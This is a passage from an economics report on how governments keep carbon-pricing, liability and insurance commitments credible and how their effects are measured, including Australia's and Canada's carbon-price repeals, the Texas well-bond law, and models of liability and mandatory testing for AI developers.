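(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision. In the example, this is the effect of the future carbon price on whether the company builds. By the second period the company has already decided, so the government ignores this effect. Even honest, far-sighted ministers can make this mistake.

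Most companies are unsure what a government will do. If q is the chance that the government cuts the price to zero as soon as the plant opens, the company expects to save (1 − q) × $800 million, and builds only if q is below 37.5 per cent. At 40 per cent, the announced price of $80 has an expected value of $48 per tonne, below the plant's cost of $50. The government could announce $84 instead, but a higher price might also make repeal more likely.

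Australian companies faced this kind of doubt from the start. Jotzo, Jordan and Fabian (2012), in *Policy Uncertainty about Australia's Carbon Price*, surveyed carbon pricing experts and found that 40 per cent expected the country's new scheme to be repealed. The experts' forecasts of the 2020 price had a 60 per cent confidence interval of zero to A$25 a tonne. Some incentive remained despite the doubt, since 69 per cent of respondents from large emitters said their companies had already cut emissions in anticipation of a carbon price.

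In *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) measured how much uncertainty about the carbon price matters to firms. They asked 830 German manufacturers to each rate five hypothetical investments from −5 to +5, and randomly varied the expected carbon price and the uncertainty around it. Raising the expected price from €50 to €200 a tonne increased the average rating by 1.38 points. Widening the possible range from zero to plus or minus 100 per cent lowered it by 1.27 points, enough to cancel nearly all the gain from the higher price.

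Companies that saw a high risk of policy reversal also responded about half as strongly to a higher price as those that saw a low risk. This result is less certain because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Companies that considered climate policy unreliable liked the investments less overall, but responded to price almost as much as those that trusted it.

### How firmly each mechanism binds

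| Mechanism | Who can change the terms | How long the commitment lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic bond | The parties to the contract, by agreement | Until the bond matures |
| Carbon tax | The legislature, or ministers if the law lets them set the rate | Until a government wants to end it |
| Liability | The legislature, before or after an accident; courts, as they reinterpret the law | Until a legislature caps or waives it |

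Of the three mechanisms, a pandemic bond is the hardest to back out of. The World Bank already held the investors' capital in 2020, so the investors could not refuse to pay when the pandemic met the trigger. But the contract lasted only three years, and nothing obliged the Bank to renew it.

Governments are most likely to limit liability after a disaster, just when it is needed, because they may want to save a company that employs many people or provides an essential service. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and set up a public fund for victims. Lobbying can also lead a government to limit liability without a disaster. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, including suits already in court.

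A company that expects such help takes less care. Suppose an AI developer could pay for a $50 billion accident but sees a 50 per cent chance that the legislature would cap its damages at $10 billion. It then expects to pay $30 billion, so a precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $300 million to it instead of $500 million. Compulsory insurance makes a waiver less tempting, because the insurer can pay victims without the company going bankrupt.

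### Australia, France and Canada

Australia's carbon pricing scheme began in July 2012 with a fixed price of A$23 a tonne, and Jotzo notes that it was due to switch to a flexible price linked to the European market in 2015. Tony Abbott, the conservative opposition leader, made a "blood oath" to repeal it and won the 2013 election. The Senate rejected the repeal bills in March 2014, but new senators took their seats on 1 July. The Senate then approved the repeal by 39 votes to 32 on 17 July, according to National Law Review's *Australia Repeals Carbon Tax* (2014).

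*Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) attributes the repeal to industry lobbying, exaggerated claims about living costs, and anger at what opponents called Prime Minister Julia Gillard's broken promise. Her government had cut income taxes and helped poorer households with energy bills, but had not clearly connected these measures to the carbon price. *Australia's repeal of its carbon tax* (Legal Planet, 2014) blames the tax's simplicity, which made it easy for opponents to link the tax to rising energy costs.

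France kept its carbon tax but gave up on raising it. The rate was €44.60 a tonne in 2018 and was due to reach €55 in January 2019 and about €86 by 2022. The Yellow Vests, a protest movement, began blocking roads on 17 November 2018. Many of them depended on their cars, oil prices had already made diesel more expensive, and the government had recently cut taxes on wealth. In early December the government suspended the rise and then cancelled it.

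Canada's federal charge on fuel began in 2019 at C$20 a tonne of emissions, and the government later planned to raise it to C$170 by 2030. The increases took effect each April without a new vote, but this gave opponents a regular occasion to protest. Provinces challenged the charge in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2021. Conservative politicians campaigned to "axe the tax" as living costs rose. After a leadership crisis in Justin Trudeau's Liberal government in late 2024, his Liberal successor, Mark Carney, ended the charge.

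The way Carney ended the charge shows how little protection a statute can give. The cabinet cut the rate to zero by an order on 15 March 2025 and left the law unchanged (Brosseau, Good and colleagues, *Bill C-4*, 2025). The charge stopped on 1 April. Parliament did not remove it from the law until 12 March 2026 (Department of Finance Canada, *Legislation to make life more affordable receives Royal Assent*, 2026).

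These cases only partly fit the theory of time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott assume that society has a single, agreed objective and that the government still shares it when it breaks its promise. Carney's decision fits best, since the party that created the charge also removed it. Abbott, by contrast, had never supported Australia's scheme and had told voters he would end it. Investors lose the same amount either way, but a device that stops a government from breaking its own promise is easier to defend than one that stops voters from choosing a different policy.

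### Carbon prices that survived

Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor a tonne, as part of a reform that also cut income taxes. Left-wing and right-wing governments have kept it, and the rate has risen to well over 1,000 kronor, one of the highest in the world. For more than two decades industry paid a lower rate than households, which reduced opposition from companies with foreign competitors but left some of their emissions underpriced. The tax still faces some political pressure. When fuel prices jumped in 2022, Sweden cut a separate energy tax on petrol and diesel.

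Canada kept its price on industrial emissions when it removed the consumer charge. The government intended to strengthen the industrial price, according to *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (Government of Canada, 2025). Logg-Scarvell argues that giving industry its own scheme divided the opposition, and that many large companies came to support it because they wanted predictable rules. The consumer charge was also a smaller part of Canada's climate policy than the argument over it suggested. Brosseau and colleagues cite an estimate that it would have accounted for 8 to 9 per cent of the emissions reductions from Canada's policies in 2030.

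Carbon pricing has grown worldwide despite the repeals. Carbon prices covered about 12 per cent of the world's emissions in 2014, when Australia was debating repealing its carbon price, according to St John and Swoboda (2014), in *Bills Digest no. 3 2014–15*. By May 2026, 87 carbon taxes and trading systems covered just over 29 per cent, according to the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026). Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026) lists India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam among the countries with new schemes.

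The average price was still about $21 a tonne, far below the EPA's $190 estimate of the harm. Governments collected $107 billion in 2025, only about $2 for each tonne of greenhouse gas emitted worldwide, because most emissions carry no price and many companies receive free permits.

Most carbon pricing revenue comes from trading systems, which cap emissions and let companies buy and sell permits. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026) reports that revenue from these systems rose by 13 per cent in 2025 to more than $80 billion, while carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent to $27 billion, largely because of Canada. Trading systems may be easier to keep in force than taxes because consumers seldom see the cost of permits as a separate charge. Companies that have bought permits would also lose money if the government abolished the scheme.

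### Paying the revenue to households

A rebate might protect a carbon tax by giving voters a payment they would lose if the tax were repealed. Canada's parliamentary budget officer estimated that the average household in each province with the federal charge received more from the rebate than it paid in carbon charges. A family of four in Alberta received C$456 in the final payment in April 2025.

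Many recipients did not notice their carbon rebates. Researchers surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Soon after the first rebates, only 55 per cent of respondents in Ontario and 75 per cent in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess of the rebate's size in Ontario was C$149, while the true average was C$217. Over the whole period, support for carbon pricing hardly changed in Ontario and rose five percentage points in Saskatchewan, to 32 per cent.

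Showing some respondents their actual rebate did not change support for the tax, but it led more people to conclude that the rebate did not cover their costs. This shift in opinion about the rebate was concentrated among Conservative voters. Perhaps a specific figure made them think harder about what they paid, or they trusted their party more than the calculation.

Swiss residents knew even less about their rebate, which arrives as a discount on health insurance. In a survey of 1,050 people in December 2019, only 12 per cent knew that most of the revenue went back to the public, and 85 per cent did not know about the discount. Telling people about the discount raised support for the existing levy by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not make them more willing to accept a higher one. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the levy and the rebate.

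The Canadian survey ended before the government switched from an annual tax credit to quarterly payments, so it cannot show how well a more visible rebate works. But Canada's charge ended even with quarterly payments, while the Swiss levy has lasted since 2008 with a rebate that few people notice. This may be because the cost of the Swiss levy is less visible, since drivers do not pay it when they fill up. There is only weak evidence that a rebate helps keep a carbon tax in force, but it is still worth paying because it protects poorer households.

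### Independent bodies, contracts and delays

Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003), in *Credible carbon policy*, compare carbon policy with monetary policy. Governments were once similarly tempted to allow inflation before elections, and many responded by giving an independent central bank control of interest rates. The three economists propose doing the same for carbon, by giving control to an environmental policymaker who cares more about emissions than the government does. In the steel example, an agency that placed no value on lower energy bills would have no reason to drop the carbon price, so the company would build.

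Tax rates are harder to delegate than interest rates. People expect elected politicians to decide what they pay, and a legislature that dislikes the rate can take the power back. Australia's independent Climate Change Authority could only advise. The Palmer United Party, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, agreed to repeal the carbon price but refused to abolish the authority or a public bank that lent money for clean energy, and both institutions survived. Neither imposed a visible charge, so their survival is weak evidence about whether an agency with the power to tax would last.

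A contract with the investor gives stronger protection. Suppose the government promises that whenever the carbon price is below $50, it will pay the steel plant the difference for each tonne of emissions the plant avoids. Dropping the price to zero would then cost the government $500 million over the decade for a gain it values at $100 million, so it would have no reason to do so. Germany began signing 15-year contracts of this type with industrial companies in 2024. They protect only the companies that sign them, and taxpayers bear the cost if the carbon price stays low for non-political reasons.

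Kydland and Prescott instead suggested that new rules take effect only two years after the legislature passes them, except in emergencies. Two years' notice would guarantee the steelmaker $160 million in tax savings, but it has to spend $500 million, so it would need more than six years' notice to be sure of breaking even. A short delay therefore helps mainly with investments that pay for themselves quickly, and a determined legislature could repeal the delay along with the tax.

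Scheduled reviews would let a government correct the rate at known times, perhaps every five years. They make sudden changes less likely, but each review could also attract lobbying, as Canada's annual increases attracted protest. Reviews would reassure investors more if the law limited them to new evidence about harm and excluded other considerations, such as a rise in the price of oil.

### When a commitment locks in a mistake

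A rule that nobody can change will sometimes be wrong. The World Bank's pandemic bonds could not pay for the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the contract bound both sides, even after the flaw in the cross-border condition was obvious. A mistake in a carbon tax could last much longer. The US government's estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide has ranged from $3 to $190 within a decade, and a law that permanently fixed either figure would have been hard to defend.

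The steel example shows the trade-off. Let r be the chance that scientists later find that each tonne does only $20 of harm. If the government binds itself to the $80 price, the company builds the plant, and its expected value to society is

$800 million × (1 − r) + $200 million × r − $500 million = $300 million − $600 million × r

Without the commitment, the company does not build and the government gets $100 million from dropping the price. The government does better by binding itself only if r is below one in three. Commitment is therefore most valuable when investments are expensive and irreversible but the harm is fairly well understood. A fixed rate is harder to justify for a new technology such as frontier AI, where estimates of the risk may change greatly within a year.

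A government can avoid part of this dilemma by committing to a method for setting the rate, such as adjusting it to emissions, or by protecting past investors while it changes the price for everyone else. In the example, it could lower the carbon price to $20 and still honour the steelmaker's contract. Taxpayers would lose money on that plant, but the next company would have more reason to trust the government.

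### Whether regulators' rules last longer

Companies can also wait for a regulation to be suspended or repealed. In 2015 the EPA set limits on carbon dioxide from US power stations. The Supreme Court suspended them in February 2016, and the EPA repealed them in 2019 before they had taken effect. US policy on dangerous pathogen research changed four times between 2014 and 2026.

Procedure protects some regulations better than it protected Canada's fuel charge. A US agency usually has to publish a proposed repeal, consider comments and defend its reasons in court, which can take years, whereas the Canadian cabinet's order took effect in just over two weeks. Rules can also survive because they require little. Australia's conservative government created emissions limits for large industrial sites, known as the Safeguard Mechanism, but for years left them too weak to have much effect. The limits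 outlasted the country's carbon price, and a Labor government that took office in 2022 turned them into its main climate policy.

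## Checking whether the mechanism reduced harm

After a government introduces a carbon tax, emissions can fall because of the tax or because of a recession, a mild winter or cheap natural gas. To find out whether a mechanism worked, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by studying a similar place or group of companies that the mechanism did not cover.

### Finding a fair comparison

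The most common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = change where the rule applied − change where it did not

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that required all oil and gas producers to carry a bond against environmental costs they might leave behind in bankruptcy. Over the next five years, blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 0.0047 per active drilling rig per month, or 66 per cent. But they also fell by about 0.0010 per rig per month in neighbouring Louisiana, which the law did not cover. The difference between the two states, 0.0037, amounts to a drop of 51 per cent, according to the article's *Online Appendix*.

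This method assumes that, without the law, blowouts would have changed by the same amount in both states. Nobody can observe whether that is true. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable, but another change that affected only Texas at about the same time would still distort the result.

Researchers can compare companies more closely when a rule reaches them on different dates. Texas producers needed a bond when they next renewed their annual licence, and their renewal month depended on when they had first applied for a licence. In September 2002, producers with spring renewals already had bonds, while otherwise similar producers with winter renewals did not. Boomhower found that output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5 per cent once they had bonds. In the three years before this phase-in and the three years after it, renewing a licence had no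 measurable effect on output.

### What carbon prices achieved

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, searched 16,748 articles and found 80 that estimated the effect of a carbon tax or trading system on emissions, covering 21 schemes in total. On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4 per cent compared with what they would otherwise have been. Seventeen of the schemes produced statistically significant cuts, ranging from 5 to 21 per cent.

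The average is probably too high because of publication bias. Journals prefer clear results, and a study with little data gets a clear result only if its estimate happens to be large. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore recalculated the average using only the roughly 30 per cent of estimates with enough data to detect a realistic effect. The average fell to 6.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.6 to 8.1 per cent.

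They also judged 46 per cent of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, for example because the comparison group was unsuitable or another policy had begun at the same time. Excluding these studies hardly changed the average, but it left no evidence on Australia's repealed carbon price. The collection also has no separate estimate for Switzerland's heating levy, so it cannot show whether a rate that rises automatically works better than one a legislature sets.

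The schemes with the highest prices did not achieve the largest cuts. The table gives four examples, before any correction for publication bias.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne (2010 dollars) | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Trading system for power stations in north-eastern US states | $3 | 21% |
| Eight pilot trading systems in China | Below $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia's carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |
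| European Union's trading system | $20 | 7.3% |

One likely reason is that cutting emissions was cheaper in China. Chinese companies may also have taken even a low price as a sign that stricter policies were coming. The US scheme began just as shale gas was becoming cheap, which helped power companies across the country give up coal. The participating states still cut emissions much more than other states, but $3 a tonne seems too little to explain a fall of a fifth, and the estimate shrinks after the correction for publication bias.

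Research on fuel prices is more useful for predicting what would happen if one government raised its carbon price, which these comparisons between schemes do not show. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite reviews which found that a 1 per cent increase in fuel prices reduces consumption by 0.31 to 0.85 per cent in the long run. A tax that added 10 per cent to the price would therefore cut fuel use by roughly 3 to 8 per cent. Some studies, mostly of British Columbia, suggest that people respond more strongly to a carbon tax than to an equal rise in the market price.

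Studies that followed a scheme for longer tended to find larger cuts in emissions, perhaps because companies need time to replace equipment. The choice between a tax and a trading system did not explain the differences in results. This is consistent with Weitzman's analysis, which concerns the costs and benefits of each instrument when the government is uncertain, not the average cut in emissions.

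There is little evidence on the effect of carbon taxes at the prices economists recommend. Fewer than ten studies covered schemes with an average price above $30 a tonne, so nobody can say from experience how much a tax of $190 would reduce emissions. Partial coverage also limits the total effect. The European system applies to about 38 per cent of emissions in the countries that take part. If it cut those emissions by 7.3 per cent, the countries' total emissions would fall by less than 3 per cent.

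### Carbon prices beside standards and subsidies

A review of carbon prices cannot show whether a regulator would have done better. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of policy. The study used a computer search to find sudden, lasting falls in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry or transport in 41 countries, after allowing for economic growth, population and weather. It then checked which of about 1,500 policies had started or become stricter around the same time.

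The search found 69 large falls in emissions, averaging 19.4 per cent, and 63 of them coincided with at least one policy. Taxation, which included carbon taxes, fuel taxes and emissions trading, was the only type of policy that did about as well alone as in combination, or better, in every sector. Other policies usually did better in combination. For example, emissions from buildings fell by an average of about 32 per cent when bans on fossil-fuel heating were combined with other policies, but by only about 13 per cent when the bans were used alone.

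The best policy also depended on the sector and the country. In the industrial sector of developed countries, pricing alone accounted for 43 per cent of the successes. In the electricity sector of developing countries, Stechemesser and colleagues found no successes that involved pricing, although about 13 per cent of the policies there included it. Subsidies alone accounted for two-thirds of the successes and regulation alone for the rest, but there were only a few cases.

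OECD's *What works* (2025) attributes the weak record of carbon pricing in developing countries' electricity sectors partly to low prices. But China's pilot schemes cut emissions at less than $8 a tonne, so low prices cannot be the whole explanation. Where the state controls electricity prices or decides which power stations run, a carbon price may have little effect on which fuel they burn.

This method can detect only large effects, of at least 4.5 to 13 per cent. It might have missed British Columbia's 5.4 per cent cut, so a policy's absence from the 63 successes does not mean that it failed. Some of the matches are also probably coincidences. If 1,500 policies had started at random across 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, about half of all two-year periods in a given country and sector would have contained at least one. The actual share of matches, 91 per cent, is well above that,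 but the method cannot show which of several simultaneous policies caused a reduction.

It may be impossible to tell how much Britain's minimum carbon price for power companies reduced emissions. The government set the price in 2013, and the electricity sector's emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016. Earlier studies attributed most of the fall to the price, but Britain had also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewable energy and announced that it would close its coal plants. A company deciding whether to repair an old coal plant would have considered all of these policies along with the carbon price.

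### Liability, small companies and bonds

In theory, liability should do least to restrain companies that have little to lose. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015) describes an early test by Anna Alberini and David Austin that is consistent with this. Their 2002 study compared toxic releases in US states with strict liability and states with negligence rules. Accidents were less likely under strict liability, except among the smallest firms.

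Liability may even move dangerous work to small firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued that the number of small companies in hazardous US industries had grown during the 1970s, as courts began to enforce liability for slow-acting dangers such as workplace carcinogens. Boomhower is cautious about both studies because states and industries differ in many ways besides their liability rules.

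The Texas bond law gives stronger evidence, because producers could not choose when it would apply to them. It drove many small firms to close or sell up but hardly affected large ones. The table shows the share of producers that left the industry in the year before bonds became compulsory and in the year the requirement took effect.

| Size of producer | Exits in the year to February 2002 | Exits in the year to February 2003 |
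|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The companies that remained left less damage behind. Before the law, companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total, and afterwards about three. These orphan wells, which their operators did not plug before going out of business, can leak into groundwater. Their number fell by 65 per cent relative to the number of sites the departing companies had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter across the industry. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the improvement came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. It came partly from better practice and partly because the drillers with the worst records left.

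The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for exits. Boomhower measured them from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, but no producer needed a bond under it until March 2002. Some producers may have improved early to get a cheaper bond. Another change in Texas in 2001 could also explain part of the drop, although Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules and found them mostly procedural.

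Texas already had water protection rules before 2001, so these results measure the effect of adding a bond to regulation, not of replacing regulation with one. The rules had not been enough to stop small drillers from polluting. After the law took effect, a violation could make a driller's bond more expensive, and violations fell even though the rules had not changed.

Abandoned wells nevertheless remain a problem. Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, and more than 159,000 inactive wells could join them if their operators fail, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). This is consistent with Boomhower's estimate, because the bonds could reduce the number of newly abandoned wells without eliminating them. The bonds are often too small. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that those required in 11 of 13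 US states would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

Companies can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026) reports that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not. The gap was largest when the buyer was small. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a rich company has a reason to sell its old wells to one that may go bankrupt before plugging them. Some buyers may have a good reason to keep old wells open because they can run them more cheaply, but that would not explain why they leave idle wells unplugged.

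### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

Since the late 1980s, US federal rules have required petrol stations to show that they can pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to cover the cost. The funds charged every station the same price whether its tanks were old bare steel, which corrodes, or new fibreglass, which does not. Replacing a dangerous tank therefore did not reduce what the owner paid the fund.

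By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois rescued its fund by raising the tax on petrol, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with those in neighbouring states that kept their funds. After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other states. Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in cleanup costs at $125,000 per leak.

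Studies of insurance often struggle to separate moral hazard from the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover. This study avoided that problem because owners had no real choice between state and private cover. Everyone preferred a subsidised state fund where one existed, and nobody in Michigan could use one after the change. Owners with private policies might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, which would look like an improvement in the data, but a federal penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak made hiding one risky. The study also depends on a single state's change of policy, so anything else that happened only in Michigan could have affected the result.

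The comparison between insurance priced by risk and insurance at a flat price supports the earlier argument that a premium or government fee encourages companies to take care only if it reflects how careful they are. It does not show that insurance makes companies safer than having none.

Federal technical standards applied in all these states. New tanks had to resist corrosion and have leak detection from the start, while owners of existing tanks had until December 1993 to add leak detection and December 1998 to add corrosion protection. Leaks should therefore have declined everywhere. Comparing the states removes this decline and anything else they shared, so Michigan's extra improvement came on top of whatever the standards achieved.

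*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* suggests that standards might not be enough for fuel tanks because regulators lacked the resources to monitor every firm. Firms could therefore ignore the rules, and small ones could escape fines by declaring bankruptcy. An insurer has fewer customers to check than a national regulator and loses money if it misses a corroding tank. This advantage depends on the number of sites, so it would be much smaller for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a few developers to inspect.

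### Car insurance and road deaths

Weaker liability appears to make drivers less careful. Sixteen US states had adopted no-fault car insurance by 1975. Under this system, drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries whoever caused the accident, and the law limits their right to sue the other driver. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimates that limiting liability in this way increased road deaths by about 6 per cent, using data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

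Earlier researchers disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased traffic deaths. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that they did, Paul Zador and Adrian Lund found the opposite with more years of data, and others found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia point out that states limited liability and made insurance compulsory at the same time, and that the earlier studies had not separated the two effects. They used states and years without no-fault laws to estimate the effect of compulsory insurance, which let them isolate the effect of limiting liability.

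Compulsory insurance also made roads less safe. Cohen and Dehejia found that deaths rose as more drivers became insured, which they attribute to moral hazard. *On the road again*, a later study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found that higher minimum levels of cover were also associated with higher death rates. Compulsory insurance still pays people whom an uninsured driver could not compensate, so neither result means that states should abolish it. But legislatures cannot assume that requiring insurance will also prevent accidents.

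The driver studies and the evidence from Michigan seem to conflict because they made different comparisons. Michigan's station owners moved from flat-price insurance to insurance that rewarded safety, while the drivers moved from having no insurance, and some of their own money at stake, to having an insurer pay. Insurers can also inspect a fuel tank and record its age and material, but during the period studied they could not watch how customers drove. Compulsory insurance for AI developers could resemble either case, depending on how well insurers can observe the precautions that matter.

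### From frequent harms to rare catastrophes

All of these studies had many events to count. Suppose that 50 countries each have a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a catastrophic laboratory leak, and that 25 of them adopt a charge that halves the risk. The expected number of leaks over the next 20 years is

25 × 20 × 0.001 + 25 × 20 × 0.0005 = 0.75

There is a 47 per cent chance that no leak would happen anywhere, and researchers would then learn nothing about the charge from the comparison. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, they would need to observe about 68 catastrophes, which would take roughly 1,800 years.

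Staggered adoption does not solve the shortage of data, because it only helps researchers learn more from events that occur. Comparison groups may not exist for AI either, since a handful of companies develop frontier AI and a law in one large country could cover most of them at once. Data on pandemic financing are also scarce, because the World Bank's bonds paid out only once. No comparison is possible for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to study it.

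Evidence from ordinary conditions is most useful for judging catastrophic risk in the case of carbon prices. The same tonnes of carbon dioxide contribute to mild and extreme warming, so a tax that cuts emissions by 7 per cent reduces the cause of both. Researchers can therefore know that the tax makes a climate catastrophe less likely without observing one, but they need climate models to estimate by how much. The 7 per cent figure comes mostly from schemes with low prices.

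For liability and insurance, the link between ordinary accidents and catastrophes is weaker. Suppose an industry has 100 small accidents a year, 90 from careless operation and 10 from a design flaw that could one day cause a catastrophe. If a liability rule halves the careless accidents but leaves the design flaw in place, total accidents fall by 45 per cent while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. In Texas, minor violations and blowouts fell together, which suggests they shared causes, such as poorly run companies. Blowouts were the most severe harm Boomhower measured, but they still happened often enough to count every month.

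A bond could change a driller's behaviour because a bond or an insurance policy could cover the cost of plugging a well. Nobody could buy enough cover for an accident that did $1 trillion of harm, so even the richest AI developer could escape costs through bankruptcy, much as a small driller in Texas could before the law required bonds. The finding that companies take less care when they can do this therefore applies to catastrophes more directly than the finding that bonds correct the problem.

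Researchers can study precautions instead of disasters. If some states required AI developers to carry insurance earlier than other states did, researchers could check whether the developers covered first were quicker to isolate their tests from the internet or to let outside experts inspect their models. Within a year or two, the results could show whether the requirement had changed behaviour. Researchers would still need engineering evidence and expert judgement about how catastrophes begin to assess whether the new behaviour prevents them.

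## Combining automatic mechanisms with a regulator

The Texas bond law and Michigan's change of insurance both reduced pollution in industries that officials already regulated. Many dangerous industries are similarly subject to both regulation and liability. A US drug maker must test a medicine before the government will license it, and patients can still sue if it harms them. Economists used to treat rules and liability as substitutes, and advised governments to choose whichever cost less to run.

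### A safety rule joined to negligence

Shavell had argued that a safety rule could make up for injurers who go bankrupt or escape suit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found a reason to combine the two even when every company can pay and every victim sues. A company often does not know how much care a court will demand. The working-paper version, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives the company's expected cost under negligence as

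TC(x) = C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where C(x) is the cost of taking care x, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court would find x too little. The cost to society is C(x) + A(x).

Uncertainty about how a court will rule can lead a company to take too little care or too much. The company gains less than society does from reducing harm, because it might not have to pay for the harm. But extra care also makes a finding of negligence less likely, which benefits only the company. This second incentive is weak when the legal standard is very uncertain, as with a new technology, because a little more care hardly changes the verdict, so the company takes too little care. When the standard is almost certain, a little more care makes liability much less likely, so the company takes too much.

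Suppose that if a company spends x million dollars on care, the expected harm is 32,000/x² million dollars. The best amount for society is $40 million, which leaves $20 million of expected harm. The company thinks a court is equally likely to demand any amount up to $80 million. If a safety rule sets a minimum that courts will not go below, only the higher amounts remain possible, so the company is more likely to lose in court at any level of spending below $80 million.

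| Minimum spending under the rule | What the company spends | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $36.7 million | $23.8 million |
| $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| $40 million | $45.1 million | $15.7 million |

The best rule therefore requires only half the care that society wants, and the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to take the rest. Kolstad and colleagues show that a rule combined with negligence liability should normally be weaker than a rule used alone. They also find that adding a rule makes matters worse if companies already take too much care.

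Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, pointed out a gap in the proof. The cost formula multiplies the average harm by the chance of liability, which is wrong if courts demand more care after worse accidents, because the harm in cases the company loses would then be above average. The results hold if courts award the expected harm instead of the actual harm, and if the chance of an accident does not depend on how a court would view it. The model also assumes that the regulator enforces its rule perfectly.

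If victims have no chance of winning a suit, liability adds no incentive to take care, so the rule has to require the full amount of care. Kolstad and colleagues suggest this may happen when a harm is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. A legislature could therefore set modest rules for AI accidents that a developer can pay for, but would need much stricter ones for uninsurable risks.

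### Mandatory testing joined to developer liability

A rule about care is hard to write when nobody knows how dangerous a product is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer that chooses how novel to make an AI algorithm. A more novel algorithm benefits users more, but its harm to everyone else is more uncertain. The developer can release the algorithm to the whole population at once or first test it on a small group, which reveals the harm exactly.

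Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion, equal to its value to users, and has a 10 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so society should want a test. But if the developer can lose no more than its revenue, it expects to keep $9 billion by releasing the model immediately. A mandatory test changes this decision if it shows that the model is dangerous, because damages would then take all the revenue and the developer would gain nothing from a release.

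| Who decides on testing | No liability | Liability up to the developer's revenue | Unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Too much risk | Too much risk at first; the right decision once the harm is known | Best outcome |
| Regulator requires a test | Too much risk | Best outcome, if the test is worth the delay | Best outcome, if the test is worth the delay |

In this model, requiring official approval without liability leads the developer to design algorithms that are too risky, because it pays nothing for the harm that approved algorithms do.

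The revised *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a different main result. It assumes that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator cannot observe what they believe. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent expects to pay only $2 billion in damages, so it would release the model even under unlimited liability. A tax could correct for this optimism if officials knew how large it was, but developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less tax.

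The best policy in the new version has two stages. The regulator first allows either a full release or only a test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the model. The test should grow until the information from one more user is worth no more than the expected harm from that user's access. If a release can't be reversed, as with open-weight models, the regulator has to decide once, on whatever evidence it has.

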